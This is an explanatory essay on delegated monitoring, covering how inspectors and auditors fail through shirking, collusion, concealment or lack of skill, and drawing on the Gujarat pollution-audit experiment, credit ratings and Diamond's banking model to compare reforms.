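# Delegated monitoring when the delegating party cannot check the monitor

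## Why a monitor that nobody checks may fail

In delegated monitoring, one party relies on a second to watch a third. Food regulators depend on factory inspectors, shareholders on auditors, the parties to a ceasefire on observers, and the public on outside evaluators of AI systems. Monitoring takes time, access and expertise. The party with the most at stake often has none of these, so it may also be unable to tell whether the monitoring was done.

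Suppose a regulator needs to know whether a food factory keeps its cold store at a safe temperature. It has nobody on site, so it relies on an inspector who visits once a month and files a report. The regulator is the *delegating party*, which here means whoever appoints a monitor or relies on its reports. The inspector is the *monitor* and the factory is the *monitored party*. Economists often call these three the principal, supervisor and agent. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) uses these terms, and its examples include shareholder, manager and worker, and restaurant owner, maître d' and waiter.

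The regulator cannot see how the factory runs its cold store, or whether the inspector opened the door, read the thermometer and wrote down the true figure. A *clean report*, which states that the monitor found no violation, looks the same whether or not the inspector made these checks.

### Four ways to fail

The simplest way a monitor can fail is by *shirking*, which means not making the effort to check and hiding this behind a normal-looking report. Food Safety News (2026), in *Contractor sentenced for faking food hygiene checks*, reported that a temporary inspector at an English council admitted offences over faked inspections. Colleagues in the same team had raised concerns within weeks, but few delegating parties work that closely with their monitors.

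Changing how the monitor is paid does not obviously help. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, imagines a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If Ann pays a flat wage, Bob has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. If she adds a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting a match, Bob can collect it without opening the till.

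Other monitors check but conceal what they find. *Collusion* is a side deal, open or tacit, in which the monitor hides a finding in return for some benefit. *A strategic theory of effective monitoring arrangements for international institutions* (Sanchez and Urpelainen, 2014) describes criminal networks that bribe or blackmail the inspectors of waste shipments leaving Italy. Blackmail requires no payment, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel model such threats by letting the monitored party credibly commit to retaliating against a monitor who reports it. Often the benefit is not money. Tirole cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers, so managers learned little from them about the shop floor.

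The prospect of future business can influence a monitor as a bribe would, even if nobody makes an offer. After the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, a public inquiry examined the bodies that had certified the building's cladding products. According to Inside Housing's *'Systematic dishonesty' by product manufacturers 'very significant reason' for Grenfell's deadly cladding*, the inquiry criticised one certifier, the British Board of Agrément, for "an ingrained willingness to accommodate customers".

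The monitor and the monitored party can also make a side deal before the inspection. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish paying the monitor to misreport a result from paying it not to monitor at all. The second is paid shirking, and it leaves no concealed finding for anyone to leak later.

An honest and hard-working monitor can still fail if the monitored party shows it only some of the evidence. Arconic, which made the Grenfell cladding panels, had a disastrous 2005 fire test of one version of its product and obtained a certificate covering that version without telling the certifier about the test. Something similar happened at Wang Fuk Court, a Hong Kong housing estate where a fire during renovation works killed 168 people in November 2025. Lai's *Wang Fuk Court fire report uncovers six major deficiencies in departments*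 reports an independent committee's finding that advance notice of visits by the Independent Checking Unit, the government office that supervised the works, gave contractors time to replace non-compliant materials before the inspectors arrived. According to the committee's lawyers, as reported in The Standard's *Wang Fuk Court hearing completed*, the main contractor bought a small quantity of fireproof netting as a facade for those visits.

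The remaining cause of failure is lack of skill. *Nuclear Inspections*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes two large cracks that workers at a US nuclear plant found in pipe welds in 2007, one of them running through 74% of the weld's thickness. Inspectors had passed both welds in 1999 and 2005. They had mistaken signs of the cracks in the old data for noise. Skill also varies among monitors. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used more than a thousand inspections to model how detection rates vary among federal inspectors, since a plant may have few recorded violations because its inspector missed them.

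In practice, these failures occur together. The Grenfell inquiry blamed the certifier's incompetence and its eagerness to please, and also found that the manufacturer had deceived the certifier. But the failures need different remedies. A larger fine for negligence may make a lazy inspector visit the site, but it will not help an inspector who cannot read a weld scan, or one who is misled by netting that the contractor hung up the day before.

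### When the outcome comes to light

The harm from these failures depends on what the delegating party eventually sees for itself. If customers fall ill within days of eating the factory's food, the regulator can compare the illnesses with last week's clean report. In an example from Tirole, a production engineer samples a worker's pieces for faults, and the employer sees that the pieces arrived but never learns whether they are good. If the engineer and worker can make hidden transfers to each other, they gain by under-reporting faults and sharing the proceeds, whatever the employer offers for honest reports, so the employer does best not to hire the engineer. Once the employer can observe some outcome that varies with true quality, it can tie the engineer's pay to that outcome, which gives the engineer a reason to press the worker for better work.

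Many outcomes appear late. The weld cracks came to light eight years after the first misread scan. According to The Standard's *Inspection unit relied on complaints and self-regulation before Tai Po fire*, the former head of the checking unit in Hong Kong testified that the scale of the gaps in its oversight became apparent only after the fire. A violation may also, by luck, cause no harm. If no fire had started at Wang Fuk Court, workers would have taken down the netting at the end of the works, and the records might never have shown a problem.

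Sometimes the delegating party never sees the outcome. If a container of toxic waste leaves port on false papers and ends up in the sea, the regulator may never have anything to compare with the inspector's signature. The delegating party then has only the reports, so it matters a good deal how much it can learn from them.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose the factory has a 20% chance of committing a violation in each period, independent of other periods. A diligent inspector catches 80% of violations and raises no false alarms. An idle inspector always reports "clean". The regulator does not know which type it has and initially considers the two equally likely.

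A diligent inspector files a clean report when there is no violation (probability 0.80) or when the inspection misses one (0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04), for a total probability of 0.84. An idle inspector always files one. The two types are equally likely, so the overall probability of a clean report is 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.92.

The probability that a violation occurs and the inspector files a clean report is 0.04 if the inspector is diligent and 0.20 if the inspector is idle. Each type is equally likely, so the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.12. The probability of a clean report is 0.92, so after one clean report the chance that a violation took place is 0.12 / 0.92, or 13%. If the regulator knew that the inspector was diligent, the chance would be 0.04 / 0.84, or 4.8%. The clean report also raises the chance that the inspector is idle from 50% to 0.5 / 0.92, or 54%.

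A diligent inspector produces ten clean reports in a row with probability 0.84^10, or about 0.175, while an idle one always does. If the two were equally likely at the start, ten clean reports raise the probability that the inspector is idle to 1 / (1 + 0.175), or about 85%.

| Clean reports in a row | Chance that the inspector is idle | Chance of a violation in the latest period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 13.0% |
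| 5 | 71% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 85% | 17.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 19.5% |

The right-hand column climbs back towards 20%, the chance the regulator would have assumed with no inspector at all. Each further clean report makes the regulator less inclined to believe any of them. A long clean record is evidence about the monitor as well as about the factory, and where violations are fairly common it should worry the delegating party. A single genuine finding would settle the question, since the idle inspector in this example never reports one. (In life an idle monitor can invent findings, as Bob might.)

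The example fixes the violation rate in advance, but ten clean reports may also mean that the factory is clean. Suppose the factory is equally likely to be one that never violates or one that violates in 20% of periods, and the inspector is still equally likely to be idle or not. After ten clean reports, there is a 63% chance that the inspector is idle and also a 63% chance that the factory never violates. The reports support both explanations equally, and more clean reports will not help distinguish them.

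The result also depends on the regulator's starting belief. A regulator that initially put the chance of idleness at only 5% would raise it to 23% after ten clean reports, not 85%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue more generally in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that when the data are all zeros, analysts should build background knowledge into their starting beliefs, because supposedly neutral ones can lead to conflicting conclusions.

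*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends a common shortcut to surgeons, the statistician James Hanley's "rule of three". If an event has not occurred in a number of trials, the rule sets a 95% upper limit on its chance at three divided by that number. The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed each event, so applying it to an inspector's clean reports requires knowing what share of violations the inspector catches. If the inspector catches every violation, a hundred clean reports put the upper limit on the factory's violation rate at 3%. The limit rises to 3.75% if the inspector catches four in five, and there is no limit if the inspector catches none.

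### Who monitors the monitor?

Appointing someone to check the inspector creates the same problem one level up. Hong Kong had such a hierarchy on paper. The Buildings Department had delegated its powers over the estate to the checking unit, which relied on a registered inspector attached to the project. The inquiry concluded that the firms had arranged for a nominal inspector to rubber-stamp the filings, according to The Standard's *Independent inquiry condemns contractor and consultant over deadly Wang Fuk Court fire*; both companies face criminal charges. An earlier registered inspector had died in July 2022, and the unit learned of the death only in September 2024, while handling a complaint, according to HK01's Chinese-language *宏福苑報告｜屋宇署、ICU六大缺失*. The department had never audited the unit's work on mandatory building inspections.

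The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked in 1972 who will monitor the monitor. They considered a firm whose workers produce jointly, so someone has to watch for slackers. They proposed making that person the "residual claimant", who owns the earnings left after everyone else has been paid and so loses money by monitoring badly. This removes the need for another monitor when the outcome is money and the monitor can bear the risk. Rahman sees a difficulty even then, because an owner who checks on a worker after the work is done, and must then pay for good work, would prefer not to find any. A public regulator cannot use this solution for its food inspectors, because it has no profits from safe food to sell them.

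*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture (2007), takes up the wider question. It begins with the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. If every guard needs a guard, the series never ends, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Hurwicz thought everyday experience was less bleak, and he and later economists have proposed five kinds of solution.

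An outcome seen later can give the monitor a reason to do its job, provided the monitor still has something to lose at that point. In Douglas Diamond's 1984 model of banking, for example, a bank suffers a penalty if it repays its depositors less than it promised.

A test can stand in for the missing outcome. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation. They had selfish reasons to do so, since it advanced their careers and shielded them from blame. Rahman's solution for Ann is a regular version of such a test, a contract that pays Bob only if he correctly reports whether she has secretly taken money from the till.

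A second report can check the first. Hurwicz imagines three guards in a circle: guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, replies that the circle seems open to collusion, especially because each guard has some indirect control over its own watcher. He then proves that in a straight chain, where each monitor investigates the previous monitor's accusation, nobody investigates honestly if there is any ceiling on rewards. The theorem assumes that monitors have no ethical motives and that neighbours can always strike a deal. Suppose a false accuser faces a fine of 100. The next monitor must earn at least 100 for exposing the lie, or the liar can buy its silence. But a reward of 100 tempts that monitor to make accusations without investigating. If such a blind accuser has an 80% chance of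 exposure, only a fine of at least 125 will deter it. The monitor after that then needs a reward of at least 125, the next fine must reach 156, and the amounts keep rising along the chain until they exceed any ceiling. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that extra layers of supervision will help where monitors in adjacent layers can bargain with each other.

An instrument can replace a human report. Hurwicz gives the example of a car park device that slashes the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. The device cannot be bribed, but someone has to install and maintain it.

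The last way around this problem is a monitor that cares about the result. Hurwicz calls such people "intervenors", guardians whose own standards rule out corruption and who have the power to restrain others. He believed they were rare but did exist. Voters can play a similar part out of self-interest, because the law protects them and they can remove officials who fail to uphold it. In Sanchez and Urpelainen's model of treaties, intrinsically motivated monitors generally achieve better outcomes than neutral bureaucrats. But a monitor that values cooperation among the member states has a reason to keep a violation quiet if it expects a harsh punishment to wreck that cooperation.

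## Deciding who selects and pays the monitor

In the food factory example, the regulator appointed the inspector, but more often the factory does. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe the same arrangement in company accounts, credit ratings, food safety and carbon offsets, where the monitored party picks the monitor, pays it and receives its report. In every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The arrangement costs the regulator little and lets each factory find an inspector who understands its equipment, but the monitor then depends on the party it reports on for its income.

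### How repeat business rewards leniency

Suppose the factory hires an inspection firm for $1,000 a year, of which $300 is profit. If the firm gives a clean report, there is a 90% chance that the factory rehires it the next year. If it reports a violation, the chance is 50%, because the managers start looking for a more lenient inspector. Nobody offers a bribe or asks for a false report.

A firm that always files clean reports can expect ten years of work from this factory, counting the current year, and so a total profit of $3,000 (ignoring interest). After a clean report, future work is therefore worth 0.9 × $3,000 = $2,700. After an honest report of a violation, it is worth 0.5 × $3,000 = $1,500. The honest report costs the firm $1,200, or four years' profit from that client. If the regulator detects only 2% of false reports, the penalty for one must exceed $60,000, sixty times the annual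 fee, to make honest reporting more profitable.

Lenient firms can end up inspecting most violating factories even if no inspector responds to these incentives. Suppose half of all inspection firms are strict and half are lenient, and 600 factories violate the rules every year. Each year, half of the factories with a strict firm leave it, while only a tenth of those with a lenient firm do. Those that leave pick a new firm at random. The numbers stabilize when 100 factories have strict firms and 500 have lenient ones, because 25 factories then move in each direction every year. At that point, only one violating factory in six has a strict inspector.

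Price competition encourages shirking too. A factory that wants only the certificate will look for the cheapest one, and a monitoring firm can charge less if it skips the measurements.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private audit firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

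The scheme's rules included safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But the plants chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. Duflo and colleagues noted in a 2012 draft of their paper that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business and moved into consulting.

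The researchers and the board tested a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of all 473 plants subject to these private audits in two regions to a treatment group. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Each treatment plant had to use an auditor the researchers chose at random, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The researchers also arranged *backchecks*, in which someone else repeats a sample of the monitor's work. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' plant readings, typically about ten days after the audit.

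In the second year, the researchers tied the fee to accuracy but kept the average at 45,000 rupees per audit. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some of the plants that hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. In the backchecks, 56% of pollution readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported almost 85% within it. About 29% of all the auditors' readings therefore falsely showed compliance.

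The false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit. For particulate matter (soot and dust), 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, against 19% of the backchecks. The auditors put only 7% of plants over the limit, compared with 59% in the backchecks. If plants had simply cleaned up only as far as the law required, the backchecks would have clustered just below the limit too. The auditors also recorded narrow passes for some very clean plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that this was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low reading, so it looks more like shirking than a favour to the client.

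Advance notice probably doesn't explain most of the gap between auditors' readings and backchecks. Plants knew the audit dates and could have run their pollution controls properly for the day, as the Hong Kong contractors hung fireproof netting for inspectors. An honest auditor would then record less pollution than a surprise backcheck. But the treatment plants also knew their audit dates, and most of the gap disappeared at those plants. False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new arrangement, since 39% of auditors' particulate readings at treatment plants still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of backchecks.

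The experiment also helps to separate the effect of incentives from the sorting of plants towards lenient firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms, for plants that had hired them and for plants to which the researchers had assigned them. In data from both years, the same firm's readings were on average 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treatment plants than at control plants.

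A survey measured the plants' pollution about six months after the last audits and found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. The decline was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was also too small to distinguish from chance.

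The plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, probably because the board was much more likely to penalize them. Mildly polluting plants had little to fear from better reports. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

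The size of the effect on emissions is less certain than the effect on reporting, because the estimate depends partly on a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in emissions shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They considered the high readings genuine, since the plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

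### Which parts of the reform mattered

The treatment plants received randomly assigned auditors, central payment, a higher fee and backchecks together, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of each. The sample was too small to test them separately. The researchers also doubted that some of the measures would work alone, and their cost figures support that doubt. Random assignment removes the auditor's reason to please the plant, but an auditor who took the flat fee and invented the readings would still have saved roughly 26,000 rupees in travel, sampling and laboratory charges.

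Two weaker pieces of evidence suggest that checking auditors' work and paying them for accuracy made a difference. Reported pollution at treatment plants drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. This comparison assumes that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Also, once the colleges began surprise backchecks at plants that hired their own auditors, auditors reported more accurately at such plants if one of their clients had recently been backchecked. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the whole package but much weaker evidence for changing only who selects and pays the auditor.

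3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the leadership of the Gujarat Pollution Control Board approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, then waited until 2015 for the High Court's permission. The approved changes did not include a bonus for accuracy. Software has assigned auditors across the state since March 2015, and plants pay a fixed price for the audit, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. As of 2019, the rechecks had not begun, and board officials were still reviewing the auditors' reports from their desks. None of the officials 3ie interviewed explained why. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020) records an order to continue random assignment during the pandemic.

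India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) later examined 26 of the scheme's audit reports, covering 2017 to 2019. It reported its findings in *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 review of air pollution control in Gujarat. Only six reports calculated total emissions, and five of those got the figure wrong. The auditors' air readings also did not match those from the board's inspections and from continuous monitoring devices. The board had not followed up with the auditors about the missing figures, and the public could not see the reports. CAG concluded that this defeated the scheme's purpose.

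These findings suggest that the auditors' work was poor in ways that random assignment could not correct and that nobody at the board was catching. They do not show that the auditors had gone back to favoring their clients in their reports. CAG does not give the direction of the mismatches, and many of its 26 plants were power stations, refineries and other large plants, unlike the small and medium-sized textile plants in the experiment.

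Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme but changed nothing, partly because they had no existing auditors to reassign and no court order behind them. The national government adopted random assignment in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes rules that assign registered auditors to projects at random, bar them from auditing former consulting clients, and have a designated agency monitor their performance. The environment ministry has since allowed these private auditors to visit plants and verify compliance, and Hindustan Times' *Env ministry amends guidelines for industries to cut repeated renewals, compliance burden* reports environmentalists' fears that industry could operate unchecked. How well the rules work will depend largely on whether the agency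 repeats any of the auditors' measurements.

### Evidence from garages, suppliers and bond issuers

No comparable experiment exists for most other audit markets, but large observational studies have similar findings. Drivers who can choose which garage tests their car's emissions can go elsewhere for the next test if the car fails. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

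Nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, so areas with many garages may also have newer and cleaner cars, which would raise the pass rate. That difference in cars would not readily explain why garages with more rivals lose more of the customers they fail. This result fits the example of the inspection firm. If competition cut the chance that a factory returns after an honest report from 50% to 20%, that report would cost the firm $2,100 instead of $1,200.

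Bennett and colleagues also argue that the problem is worse when rules restrict price competition, because a garage that cannot attract customers with a cheaper test can still attract them with an easier one. This matters for reforms like Gujarat's, since a regulator that fixes the fee but still lets clients choose the monitor may remove competition on price and intensify competition on leniency.

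Clothing and electronics brands often require their suppliers to pass audits of working conditions, which either the brand or the supplier pays for. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid and when the audit team had visited that supplier before.

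A count of reported violations is weaker evidence than a backcheck because we don't know how many violations there were to find. A supplier may have corrected its faults after the team's first visit, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those that do not. Still, the result for payment is what we would expect from the repeat-business argument, and it holds in a different industry and in many countries.

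Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued debt securities commonly paid the agencies that rated those securities. By mid-2009, 80% of the collateralised debt obligations (securities built from pools of other debts) that Standard & Poor's had rated AAA in 2005–2007 had fallen below investment grade, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited in a 2012 draft by Duflo and colleagues. These downgrades alone do not prove a conflict of interest, because honest analysts with a bad model of house prices could have made the same mistake.

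Two studies that the draft summarises address the question more directly. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its team that dealt with the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so at least some people in the agency could judge the securities more accurately than its published ratings did. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by one agency that issuers paid and another that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

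Competition among many garages may encourage leniency, but having only a few large monitors does not necessarily solve the problem, even though each has a valuable reputation to protect. The rating business was highly concentrated, and its ratings were still unreliable.

Carbon offset auditors are paid in the same way, but their task is harder. A carbon credit represents emissions that a project avoided, compared with what would have happened without it. An engineering college could repeat a Gujarat auditor's reading within days, but a second offset auditor can only make another estimate of what would have happened without the project. Buyers may also have less interest in accurate audits. A brand that buys shirts has some reason to learn about a dangerous factory, but a company that buys credits to meet a target may be content with cheap ones that look valid. If so, having the buyer pay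 the auditor instead of the seller would do less good than it appears to do in supply chains.

### Comparing the alternatives

Several arrangements weaken the tie between monitor and client, and each has its own costs.

| Arrangement | What it improves | What it leaves or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, with the monitored party paying a fixed price | The monitored party cannot shop for leniency or bargain over the fee | The monitor can still skip the work or take a side payment |
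| The regulator selects and pays from its own budget | The monitor owes nothing to the monitored party | Monitoring competes with other public spending |
| The regulator selects and pays from an industry levy | As above, at industry's expense | The regulator needs legal powers, and industry may fight the rate |
| The insurer selects and pays | The payer loses money if the monitor misses a danger | The insurer cares only about losses it covers |
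| The buyer or investor selects and pays | The payer often wants the truth | Others use the findings for free, and some buyers prefer not to know |
| Compulsory rotation | Each client's future business is worth less | Other clients still notice leniency, and knowledge of the site is lost |

The source of the money may matter less than who chooses the monitor. In Gujarat's present scheme, the plant still pays the fee, but it cannot pick the auditor or pay less for an unwelcome report. Requiring payment in advance is a weaker safeguard. In 2008, New York's attorney general secured an agreement with the rating agencies on upfront fees, which made it harder for an issuer to withhold money over a poor rating, but the issuer could still take its next security to a different agency.

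A regulator that takes over selecting auditors also has to set their fee. If the fee is below the cost of the work, it recreates the old Gujarat market, in which honest auditors lost money. If the fee is well above cost and the regulator doesn't check the work, auditors who do little keep the extra money. The experiment estimated the cost from the board's own sampling charges and added a small margin. This is feasible when every audit involves the same few measurements, but harder for an inspection of a chemical works, which may take a day or a month depending on what the inspector finds.

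Central payment also needs a permanent source of funds. The experiment used money raised for the study, so it did not test whether a government would keep paying or whether industry would accept a levy. Gujarat's industries had already gone to court to end the audits. A levy has the advantage that a plant's contribution need not depend on its own audit result, but plants could still press jointly for a lower rate, which would fund fewer inspections.

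Even with the money secured, someone at the regulator has to read the reports. The number of permits and authorisations the Gujarat board had granted rose from about 21,000 in 2008 to 73,500 in 2020, according to CAG, while the state cut the board's approved posts from 728 to 505 in 2018. A regulator may also have its own reasons to prefer favourable reports. The national rules of 2025 let a government officer's findings override an auditor's. Nida Adeel and Viraj Thakur object in *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (Law and Other Things) that official audits do not remove concerns about bias when the government owns the company. They would give an auditor's report provisional force unless the regulator can show an error or a conflict of interest, and they criticise the rules for not requiring the reports to be published.

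An insurer comes closest to Alchian and Demsetz's residual claimant, because it pays for fires its inspectors fail to prevent. The arrangement works best when the harm is large, falls on the policyholder and soon leads to a claim. It works badly for river pollution, because people downstream bear much of the damage and may never trace it to one plant. Insurers also compete for customers, so the repeat-business problem returns if a factory can switch to an insurer with a more lenient inspector, although that insurer has to weigh the business it gains from leniency against the claims it may have to pay.

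Compulsory rotation reduces the value of one client's goodwill. If the inspection firm in the earlier example can serve a factory for at most three years, an honest report costs it $228 in the first year, $120 in the second and nothing in the third, compared with $1,200 when there is no limit. In Gujarat, however, auditors were falsely passing 29% of readings even though a three-year limit was already in place. When a firm's term at one plant ends, it needs another plant to hire it, and plants can ask each other which auditors cause trouble. Rotation may work better when someone other than the client chooses the replacement.

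The main argument for letting the monitored party choose its monitor is that it knows what expertise the job requires. A financial auditor may spend much of the first year learning how a company keeps its books, and drawing a new auditor at random each year would waste that effort. The monitored party also controls access, so an outsider who needs to see a bank's internal records or an AI company's unreleased model may learn more if the staff trust them. Some clients also want accuracy rather than leniency. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, presumably because some plants wanted to know what they were emitting.

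In the supply-chain audits, less experienced and less trained teams reported fewer violations, which suggests that skill matters. But a regulator can require training and experience no matter who pays. Letting the client choose mainly adds familiarity with the particular site, and teams that had visited a supplier before also reported fewer violations. Some of those suppliers may have improved, so this does not prove that familiarity makes auditors lenient. Still, a delegating party has reason to ask for evidence before accepting that a long relationship makes an auditor more perceptive.

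For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A regulator could draw firms at random from a list of those qualified in the relevant industry and keep each in place for several years, without letting the plant dismiss it. That would preserve most of the expertise. But it would also give the auditor and the plant more time to arrange a side deal, so independent checks on the auditor's work would matter more.

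## Setting the monitor's rewards and penalties

An auditor who no longer depends on the factory for work can still take the fee and skip the measurements. The delegating party therefore has to tie the monitor's income to the quality of its work, even though the delegating party cannot see that work. Economists have developed three main ways to do this. The delegating party can make the monitor bear the losses that bad monitoring causes, take money from it when someone discovers a failure, or pay it more for a report than the monitored party would pay for silence.

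### Making the monitor bear the loss

A bank is a delegated monitor. Its depositors want it to lend their money carefully, but few of them could check on a borrower or tell whether the bank had done so. *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984) explains why they do not need to do either, and *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) illustrates the argument with a small numerical example.

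A business owner with no capital needs $1 million for a project. The project will be worth $1.4 million with probability 80% and $1 million with probability 20%, and only the owner will see which. The owner must raise the money from 10,000 savers with $100 each, who want an average return of 5%, so they must be repaid an average of $1.05 million in total.

The savers cannot rely on a share of the profits, because the owner would report none. They can instead demand a fixed sum and close the business if the owner does not pay it. In the example, closure destroys the business's entire value, so nobody gains from it, but the threat makes the owner pay whenever the owner has the money. In the bad outcome the owner can pay at most $1 million, which is less than the savers demand, so they collect only 80% of the time. To average $1.05 million, they must demand 1.05 / 0.8 = $1.3125 million, an interest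 rate of 31.25%. The other 20% of the time, they close a business worth $1 million, which wastes $200,000 on average.

A lender who knew the project's true value could avoid this waste by accepting $1 million whenever that was all the owner had. Finding out takes $200 of effort, which is little for a single large lender but adds up to $2 million if all 10,000 savers do it. The savers would rather have one banker do it, but they cannot see whether the banker monitors the business or what the banker learns. A dishonest banker could keep part of the repayment and blame the borrower.

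Diamond's answer is for the savers to treat the banker as they treated the owner. The bank owes them a fixed sum, and they close the bank if it pays any less, whatever the reason. They only have to check whether they have been paid in full.

Delegating monitoring to a bank achieves nothing if the bank makes only one loan. When the project turns out badly, the banker discovers the owner has only $1 million and accepts it. But the bank has promised the savers more than $1 million, so the savers close the bank exactly as often as they would have closed the business if they had lent to it directly.

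Now suppose the bank lends $1 million to each of two businesses whose results are independent. Both do well with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, exactly one does well with probability 0.32, and both do badly with probability 0.04. If the profit on a good loan can cover the shortfall on a bad one, the bank pays its savers in full 96% of the time. The savers put in $2 million and want $2.1 million back on average, so the bank has to promise them 2.1 / 0.96 = $2.1875 million, an interest rate of about 9.4%.

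The bank must charge borrowers enough to keep this promise when one of them does badly. It then collects $1 million from that borrower and the full repayment, X, from the other, so X must be at least $1.1875 million. The banker also needs a reason to monitor. Monitoring brings the banker nothing if both borrowers can pay in full, and nothing if both do badly, since the bank closes anyway. It pays off in the 32% of cases with one bad loan, when it lets the banker recover $1 million from a borrower who would otherwise pay nothing. Monitoring both loans takes $400 of effort, so in millions of dollars the banker will do it if

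0.32 × (1 + X − 2.1875) ≥ 0.0004.

This gives X ≥ 1.18875, barely more than the bank needed anyway. Borrowers now pay about 18.9% instead of 31.25%, and the savers still get 5%.

The banker earns $122,000 on average, far more than the $400 cost of monitoring both loans. Competition between bankers cannot remove this surplus, because losing it is the only penalty a banker without capital can face. Per loan, delegation costs $60,800 in surplus profit and $40,000 in expected losses when the bank fails, or $100,800 together. (Diamond gives $140,800 because he counts the failure losses on both loans against each one.) Adding $200 for monitoring brings the total to $101,000, about half the $200,000 wasted on average when nobody monitors.

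Both costs shrink as the bank makes more loans. In a large portfolio of independent loans, the share that goes bad is very close to 20%, so a bank that monitors almost never falls short. Savers cannot distinguish bad luck from bad monitoring with one loan, but bad luck averages out over thousands, so a large shortfall suggests bad monitoring. The profit needed to keep the banker working also approaches zero. In the limit, delegation itself costs nothing, even though nobody watches the banker. Borrowers promise $1.06275 million and pay 5.02% on average, of which 5% goes to the savers and 0.02% covers the monitoring.

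### Correlated, oversized and rare losses

Diamond warns that this limit is too optimistic, because real borrowers tend to default together. Suppose that in 5% of years, a recession leaves every business in the example with only $1 million. The bank cannot pay its savers in those years, and the expected loss per loan never falls below $50,000, however many loans it makes. The savers also punish bankers who did everything right. But if they forgive failures during recessions, a banker who never monitored can use the recession as an excuse.

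Diamond advises banks to get rid of risks that monitoring cannot affect, for example by hedging against changes in interest rates. Likewise, an insurer that inspects factories should pay for the fires that a good inspection would prevent, but making it pay for earthquake damage does not improve its inspections and may bankrupt it.

A monitor can also lose no more than it owns. Suppose a chemical works has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that causes $100 million of damage, and proper inspection halves that chance. Inspection then prevents an average of $50,000 of damage a year, so it is worth doing if it costs $20,000. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would inspect properly, but one with $1 million in assets would go bankrupt after an accident. Proper inspection saves that firm only $500 a year on average, so it does better by skipping the inspection and keeping the $20,000.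 The problem gets worse when a monitor is already in trouble. Diamond notes that a banker who expects the bank to fail will cut back on monitoring.

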